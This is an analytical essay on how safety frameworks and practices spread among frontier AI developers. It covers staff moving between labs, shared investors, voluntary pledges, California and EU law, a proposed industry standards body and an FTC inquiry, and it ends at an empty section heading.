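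Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, had earlier used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees stay for two years.

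| Developer | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If professionals were interchangeable, moves in the two directions should be closer to balance. Some of the imbalance comes from growth, though, because a company whose staff more than doubles every year has to hire many people, and its rivals are an obvious source.

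Neither set of figures separates safety staff from other staff. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, the people with the most power to introduce a safety practice. So the counts show that many people move between developers, but not whether they bring safety practices with them.

California law makes it easy for staff to move between developers. The state voids most non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all have their headquarters there. Google DeepMind's main office is in London, where courts can enforce such agreements if the terms are reasonable. Fortune (June 2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict non-competes to keep elite researchers. Even in California, trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take confidential documents, but they still know how to run a good test.

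### What Anthropic's founders took from OpenAI

A group that left OpenAI together founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers. Fortune (December 2025) attributed their departure partly to concern that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and attributes the whole group's departure to disagreement about safety.

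The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic continued their research programme there. In 2017 Dario Amodei helped develop a way of training a model by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they preferred. Anthropic trained its early assistants this way, then altered the method to create Constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Chris Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks at OpenAI and continued that work at Anthropic.

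The people, methods and dates are all documented. The claim that Anthropic would have worked differently without these people is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since they founded the company. OpenAI also kept using human feedback, so the two developers share the method because of their common origin. An observer who saw only the finished models might conclude that one developer had copied the other.

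The founders could not have brought a frontier safety framework with them, because none existed until 2023. Anthropic credited ARC Evals for its approach, but that group's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. So had Paul Christiano, who set up the organization in which ARC Evals began and was another of the researchers behind the 2017 method.

Jan Leike is a clearer case of one person taking a line of research from one developer to another. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month to work on much the same problems. One was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question on which his OpenAI team had published research five months earlier. Anthropic was already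 researching supervision, so Leike strengthened existing work there. OpenAI, meanwhile, dissolved the Superalignment team.

### A head of preparedness from Anthropic

In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, leaving AI safety work at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the post responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". Six months later OpenAI was rewriting its frontier safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework.

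*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its framework because its model Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Almost any developer would revisit its policy at that point, whoever was in charge, so the revision is weak evidence that Scandinaro brought Anthropic's practices to OpenAI. Scandinaro may still have influenced the new version's content, and comparing its text with Anthropic's policy would be one way to find out.

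Scandinaro's authority is also in doubt. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI hired a rival's specialist and within half a year removed the staff who would have put their ideas into practice.

### College presidents who changed colleges

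Researchers have better evidence from American higher education that leaders carry practices with them. Liberal arts colleges traditionally taught subjects such as history and philosophy, and many of their staff saw professional programmes, such as business degrees, as a betrayal of the college's purpose. In *Executive migration and institutional change*, Kraatz and Moore (2002) found that during the 1970s and 1980s these colleges were more likely to adopt professional programmes when their president had recently come from a college that already had them.

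They were also more likely to do so when the president came from a college of lower status. This result suggests that presidents brought attitudes as well as knowledge. A president from a less prestigious college may have felt less bound by the old ideal.

Trustees who had already decided to offer business degrees would look for a president who had run them, so the appointment may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. A purely statistical comparison has trouble ruling this out, because colleges don't choose presidents at random. The same worry applies to OpenAI, which had a preparedness team and a framework for more than two years before it hired Scandinaro.

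Similar evidence comes from the semiconductor industry, where firms tended to enter product markets that a newly hired executive already knew. The effect was stronger when the executive came from research or engineering and when the firm's top team was small. This suggests that a researcher who joins a start-up's leadership would change their new employer more than one who joins Google.

Neither result means that staff moves make a whole field uniform. College presidents can carry a practice from one college to another while the field as a whole becomes more varied, as American colleges' programmes did in the research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson reviewed.

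### Whether moves sort people instead of mixing them

Staff moves make developers more alike if the people who leave resemble the people who stay, but can make them less alike if they don't. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 researchers, and 60 at A and 40 at B would put safety ahead of speed. If ten people picked at random leave each developer for the other, A ends up with 58 such researchers on average and B with 42, so the gap narrows from 20 to 16. If instead all ten who leave B put safety first and none of the ten who leave A do, A ends up with 70 and B with 30, so the gap doubles to 40.

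*Pathways to AGI* describes a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers go to Anthropic. This is an interpretation of prominent cases, not a count. The general flow of staff to Anthropic can't confirm the pattern either, because people have many reasons to go there that are unrelated to safety. DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. SignalFire points to Anthropic's culture, its flexible working and the popularity of its product with programmers.

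The known departures of safety staff since 2024 give a mixed picture:

- Leike's move fits the sorting argument well, especially as OpenAI closed the team he left.
- Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, left in November 2024 and helped found a new company, Thinking Machines Lab. That took experience away from OpenAI without adding it to Anthropic.
- Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI, against the supposed direction.
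- Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices in public. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, report that a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon that people building AI believe it could kill everyone.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced the departure of one of its top safety and policy executives. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, connects the departure with several former OpenAI employees already at Anthropic. But the departure alone doesn't show sorting, which also depends on where people go.

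So sorting probably happens, mainly from OpenAI to Anthropic, but the departures that made the news are too few to show how strong it is. Coxon's resignation also shows that the developer that attracts the most safety-minded people can lose them for the same reason its rivals do.

Practices need not diverge when staff sort themselves among developers. A developer that loses researchers over safety has a reason to improve, which is how Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must prioritize safety to keep top researchers. Staff who stay can use the same leverage. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its policy positions ultimately follow from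 what its technology can do. Both accounts could be true, and the employees had a reason to exaggerate their influence.

A developer that loses staff is worst off when it keeps the policy but loses the people who believed in it. Ritti and Goldner argue that staff come to defend their own functions and so make ceremonial functions real, but this depends on those staff staying. If the people who wrote a framework leave for a rival, its text may stay the same, with nobody left who would object when a manager wants to skip a test.

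### Ties that need no one to move

Besides hiring each other's staff, developers meet through a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members compare methods of testing and safeguarding models and publish joint reports on these methods. In 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

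METR's comparison of frameworks can be used to roughly check DiMaggio and Powell's prediction about trade associations. The six companies in the forum cover an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements, compared with 6.0 for the other six companies. Without the three early adopters, whose policies shaped METR's list, the remaining members (Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) still average 8.7. Five of the six members cover the risk of automated AI research, compared with one of the six other companies.

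Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all belonged to the forum before they published a framework, so the forum could have influenced them. However, its members are mostly large companies with strong models, and they might have written thorough frameworks anyway. xAI is the most useful exception because it has strong models but stayed outside the forum, and its framework is thin. G42 is a counterexample, since it wrote a full framework without being a member, though with SaferAI's help.

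Cooperation has since gone beyond the forum's reports. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety problems with its two main competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had argued that joint safety research was one way to keep competition from becoming a race to the bottom. Joint research should make developers more alike, since they would be working from the same results.

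Outside evaluators also connect developers. METR and Apollo have worked with several, most recently as embedded assessors. Confidentiality terms stop an evaluator from telling OpenAI what it saw at Anthropic, but its staff still learn which questions are worth asking and will ask them at the next company.

Researchers at rival companies also belong to one professional community. They trained in the same university departments, attend the same conferences and argue with each other online. Curi reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed joint letters at important moments, and that more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". This resembles what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, because the signatories appealed to a standard they shared as researchers, sometimes against their own employers.

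### Whether a new hire brings the skill or only the form

A developer can copy the form of a rival's safety practice without hiring anyone, because frameworks are public and METR offers free templates. Staff hired from the rival can bring knowledge that the documents leave out, such as how to tell when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, or which results are serious enough to stop a release. If staff moves matter, their effects should therefore appear mostly in the parts of a practice that are hardest for outsiders to see.

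Such skills don't always transfer to a new employer. *Experience Matters?* (Hamori 2015) found that chief executives who had already held that job elsewhere tended to perform worse than those who had not, and suggested that experience from one company can sometimes do harm at another. Similarly, a safety specialist who learned to run tests at a developer where the safety team can delay a release may not know how to get a test taken seriously at one where it can't.

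People also adapt to their new workplace. Lee and Whitson (2025), in *Flowing with the Current and Making Waves*, propose that newcomers try to regain a sense of control by applying what they learned in their old setting and by adopting the rules of the new one. Their model suggests that a single hire may have less influence than a group, whose members can keep up their old habits among themselves. Anthropic's founders moved as a group and set the rules of their new company, while Scandinaro joined a large company that already had its own.

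Some of what makes a practice work can't move with a person. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, and only OpenAI's leaders can decide to pay for that. A specialist from a rival can tell them what the monitoring should look for, but if they won't provide the computing, the company will know about the practice without following it.

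## Pressure from shared investors and from governments

A company can also adopt a safety practice because an organization it depends on asks for it. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to become more similar to those they depend on, especially when few others could supply the same resources. AI developers depend on investors and computing suppliers, several of which back more than one developer. They also depend on governments, which can delay a model's release or fine its developer.

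### Firms that back more than one developer

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing covered by Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Few firms can meet needs on that scale, and those that can have invested in more than one AI developer.

Microsoft, for years OpenAI's main backer, held about 27 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. In return, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before it agreed, in February 2026, to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that the developer G42 helped found, has invested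 in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Backer | Holds stakes in | Supplies | Its own first framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | Computing to Anthropic and OpenAI | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Computing to both | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Computing to both | February 2025 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Chips to most developers | February 2025 |
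| MGX | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Money for data centers | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before any of the firms in the table, so on this practice the suppliers followed the companies they supply. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence made developers resemble their backers. Dependence may still affect practices that a framework doesn't show. For example, a cloud company that owns the building where a model runs can set the rules for guarding it.

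### What investors are known to have asked for

The known demands that investors have made of developers concern money and control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that would be halved if the company did not restructure by the end of the year.

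A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined three of these relationships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, some rights of consultation and control, and commitments that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's own computing services. An investor with these terms earns more when the developer trains more models, so it has little reason to ask for a pause.

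Shareholders in public companies have asked about AI risk more directly. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2023, about a fifth of the votes supported a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on AI-generated misinformation. The proposal failed, and it did not concern catastrophic risk. No investor is publicly known to have required a frontier developer to adopt a capability threshold or undergo outside testing as a condition of funding. Private contracts may contain such terms, but a developer that had accepted them would have had good reason to say so publicly.

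The companies seem to expect investors to push for growth. Anthropic gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It also reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned buyers of its shares that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects a company if shareholders later complain that they weren't told about a risk, but it does not commit Anthropic to reducing that risk.

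In OpenAI's case, public officials attached the safety terms to the investors' money. The restructuring that SoftBank wanted needed consent from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because a charity controlled the company. Before agreeing in October 2025, they obtained a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the charity's board also kept the power to halt a release.

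### What shared shareholders change in other industries

Economists speak of common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. In the standard model, a manager serves the company's shareholders in proportion to their votes, and some of those shareholders also profit from a rival. The weight w that the manager of company A puts on a dollar of company B's profit is then

w = Σ (votes in A × share of B's profit) ÷ Σ (votes in A × share of A's profit),

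with both sums running over A's shareholders. Take an investor with 10 percent of both companies, a founder with 30 percent of A alone, and other shareholders too small to matter. The weight is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1, so the manager treats a dollar earned by the rival as worth ten cents. Without the founder, w rises to 1 and the manager has no reason to compete at all. If the investor's shares carry no votes, w is zero. Court filings in the American government's case against Google's search business put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 percent, with no votes and no board seat, so on this model it should barely affect how Anthropic competes.

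The best-known evidence concerns airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that ticket prices on the average American route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate owners. Their measure combined each airline's share of a route with weights like w. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, reexamined the data and attributed the measure's correlation with prices to the market shares in it rather than to ownership. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximizing their own profits than with companies taking account of their shareholders' other holdings.

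Part of the dispute is about the mechanism, since index funds rarely tell airlines what to charge. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) proposed that shared owners don't push managers hard, and found that executives' pay depended less on performance where common ownership was greater.

Research on pollution is closer to the question of safety practices. Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. These firms focused their private discussions on large emitters in which they held sizable stakes, and companies in which they held more shares later emitted less. The association might partly reflect which companies the funds hold, but it fits the idea that an investor who holds shares across an industry loses money when one company damages the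 others.

AI investors have the same incentive in theory. If three developers were each worth $1 trillion and an accident at one halved the value of all three, an investor with 10 percent of each would lose $150 billion, while an investor with 10 percent of only the developer responsible would lose $50 billion. The shared investor should therefore be willing to pay three times as much to prevent the accident. It might also welcome a slower race, which worries competition economists but is what some safety researchers want. So far neither effect is visible. Shared investors have kept financing faster growth at all the developers they own shares in, probably because they gain from that growth every year and an accident may never happen.

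### Promises to governments

Governments began by seeking voluntary commitments. The Biden administration obtained safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which sixteen companies signed at first and twenty eventually, were more specific. Signatories agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

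Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such documents, so the other signatories were in effect promising to do what those three had done. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington-based Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares laws and pledges, suggests that the text is light because of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. By securing the pledges, the government spread a practice from early adopters to later ones. This makes coercion hard to distinguish from copying, as DiMaggio and Powell warned.

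The Seoul commitments also show that a promise without penalties can have a partial effect. The deadline led companies to publish seven frameworks, but eight signatories still had none by METR's definition, and no government punished them.

American officials have since gone back to voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the legitimacy argument when he told the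 gathering that "safety is how trust is earned".

The accord has more substance than its legal status suggests. It calls for internal audit, which signatories had not already copied from one another, since most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on it. The layered arrangement is familiar from banking. But a company can create an audit team and a board committee on paper as easily as it can publish a threshold.

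The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All five had also signed earlier pledges. DiMaggio and Powell hypothesize that repeated dealings with the state make the organizations in a field more alike, and the signatories have at least come to use the same vocabulary.

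### From promises to law

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the Code explains are legally binding under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

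California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set and test capability thresholds, protect model weights, use outside assessors and govern themselves. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

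Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on computing suppliers. None of the newer state bills that CSIS studied contains the shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, follow the Californian pattern. According to CSIS, the approaches that became law are the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice".

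Anthropic helped supply the pattern by publishing a proposed transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators, who were then debating these bills. CSIS compared the proposal with the laws. All nine texts in the comparison contain the same four duties: adopt a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish at least part of the framework.

| Duty | Did developers already do it? | Where it now applies |
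|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, twelve by February 2025 | California, New York, Illinois, EU Code |
| Secure model weights | Eleven of the twelve promised to | California, New York, Illinois, EU Code |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Sometimes, by choice | California, New York, EU Code |
| Protect whistleblowers | Unevenly | California, Illinois, EU Code |
| Submit to outside evaluation | By invitation | Illinois; EU Code with exceptions |
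| Pay a fine for breaking one's own framework | No | California |

The first two rows restate what most developers had promised. The others add new requirements, and companies have resisted one of these, outside evaluation. CSIS reports that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation but lost the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, which only requires developers to say whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluation.

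The laws also changed the threshold for a catastrophe, which had stayed the same as developers copied one another. California set it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's 2023 policy had set it far higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a developer that had copied Anthropic's definition could not rely on it in California.

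California's SB 53, however, penalizes a developer for breaking the commitments in its own safety framework without setting a standard of safety. A company that promises ten specific tests therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate testing." The law also allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold, compared with at least 3 percent under the European rules.

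An early complaint depended on this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required at that level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the text had been ambiguous. Clearer wording would have made the law easier to apply but left OpenAI more exposed, so every company's lawyers now have a reason to prefer vague wording.

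### Federal rules that companies helped to draft

The federal government has intervened more forcefully than its voluntary language suggests. CSIS reports that in June 2026 it used export controls to keep Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from anyone who was not an American citizen. This was clearly coercion, but it restricted who could use the models and did not prescribe how to make them safe.

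The US government also has less forceful standing arrangements with AI developers. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the review rules. The government did not publish the final version.

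Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described the rules based on what people briefed on them had heard. Developers could hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably in nearly finished form. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined, and the rules seemed to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. DiMaggio and Powell thought state pressure made organizations more alike because they all had to meet the same requirement. Smaller developers have not seen these rules, so they can hardly become more like the leading developers by following them.

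Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer. None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement with private evaluators only weeks before.

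Company leaders have asked for rules as well. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's version included embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

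### How courts came to accept employers' idea of compliance

Sociologists have studied a less direct way that companies shape the rules they live under. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but said little about how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organizations, used a survey of 346 organizations to show how employers filled the gap with visible arrangements, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Organizations closer to the public sector, and so more exposed to scrutiny, tended to create them sooner.

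*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) then traced the spread of internal grievance procedures. Personnel specialists told employers in their professional journals that having such a procedure would protect them in court, although the courts had given the idea little support. Employers adopted the procedures anyway, and judges grew used to seeing them. This widespread adoption made the specialists' advice correct in 1998, when the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims partly by showing that it had a reasonable complaint procedure which the employee had failed to use.

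Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it is meant to regulate. The largest test is *When Organizations Rule* (2011), in which Edelman and four colleagues coded more than a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for opinions in which the judge treated a structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. This deference increased over time. Judges deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on features of the organization that the judge could not observe directly.

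Most disputes settle without producing an opinion, so the study covers an unusual group of cases. Growing deference might also reflect real improvement in the procedures, which the researchers did not measure. But Edelman and colleagues recorded judges deferring to procedures without asking how well they worked, and a judge who never asks that cannot know whether a procedure has improved.

The same process could occur in frontier AI law because its central terms are vague, judges and officials cannot directly observe developers' testing, and companies wrote the first models of compliance. Some laws already defer to industry practice. SB 53 tells developers to describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", so a weak practice gains legal weight when enough developers adopt it. The EU lets a company show compliance by following a Code drafted with advice from companies.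 METR's free template draws on that Code, so a late adopter can copy a document whose contents have already passed from companies to regulators and back.

Employers invented their procedures after the law had passed, to show that they obeyed it, whereas AI developers published frameworks first and legislators then made them compulsory. This leaves courts less of the law's meaning to decide later, and the industry's influence came early and in the open. SB 53 also guards against empty compliance in ways the original Civil Rights Act did not, by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who report such risks.

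### A standards body of the developers' own

The next industry-made rules may come from a body that the leading developers run themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an organization that would test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which polices American brokers, is funded by their fees and is overseen by a federal agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plan with two others. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that certifies aircraft, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States.

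The companies then moved toward Hassabis's design, but without the federal agency. They were already in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies aim to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration.

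According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang had in the meantime opposed the order in public, and the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The authority would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Its working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself.

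The names under discussion also show how small this field is. They include Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. Both are former OpenAI researchers who helped develop the first frameworks. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. If either took the post, someone who helped write the template would decide what counts as following it. That could make the standard more demanding, since both know what a good test requires, but would not make it more varied.

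One argument for the body is that it could set a common standard, which developers have not reached by copying each other. They still use different tests and leave different safety margins, and a common standard would let outsiders compare them. Accrediting auditors would make it harder for developers to hire a lenient one. Hassabis argued that industry money would be needed to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. If the body required every member to report accidents and near misses, developers could learn from those results as well as from each other's documents.

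Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Axios points out that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 20 percent at one earning $100 million.

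The strength of the charge depends on who has to join. The plan 李 describes would leave Meta and many makers of open models out of the first round. They would avoid the cost at first but have no say in the standard, which would apply to them later, once their models crossed a threshold set by their competitors. An exemption by revenue, as in SB 53, would address the complaint about cost but not the one about who writes the standard.

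FINRA is a poor precedent for a body without a supervisor. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine and expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and to a board that includes directors who represent the public. Stan reports that the AI authority's enforcement powers had not been specified. A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum, quoted by 李, doubted that another organization would solve anything and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry. Setting up a body for that reason is a form of decoupling.

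The US government may approve a self-regulatory body for AI companies without controlling it. In early October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The Council on Foreign Relations expects him to implicitly approve a self-regulatory body for the AI companies, and advises that banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups should help set its standards.

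### Whether a published safety claim binds

The Federal Trade Commission can already test what developers publish, using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). It had not accused either company of breaking the law.

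Under the commission's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. This clearly covers a company that tells customers its assistant has protections it lacks. The test is harder to apply to a frontier safety framework, because the framework mostly concerns attacks that might kill people other than the customer, and a customer who wants help with everyday tasks may not have relied on it. The commission would have to argue that people choose a developer partly because it seems responsible, which would be easier if the developer advertised its caution.

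Privacy law offers a precedent. From about 2000 the Federal Trade Commission treated a company's violation of its own privacy policy as deception, although American law did not then require most companies to have one. Solove and Hartzog (2014) showed in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, which other companies' lawyers read as if they were court rulings. Voluntary statements thus became enforceable, and companies responded both by handling data better and by writing policies that promised less.

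AI developers face the same choice, but it affects some more than others. A company with a detailed framework gives investigators more claims to check than a company with a vague one, and a company that publishes nothing gives them none. If the inquiry ended in penalties for specific claims, other developers would have reason to copy the vaguest framework the commission had left alone. The commission could avoid this by also pursuing companies whose claims are too loose to mean anything. Its rules on unfair practices might allow this, but these cases would be much harder to prove.

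### Form or conduct

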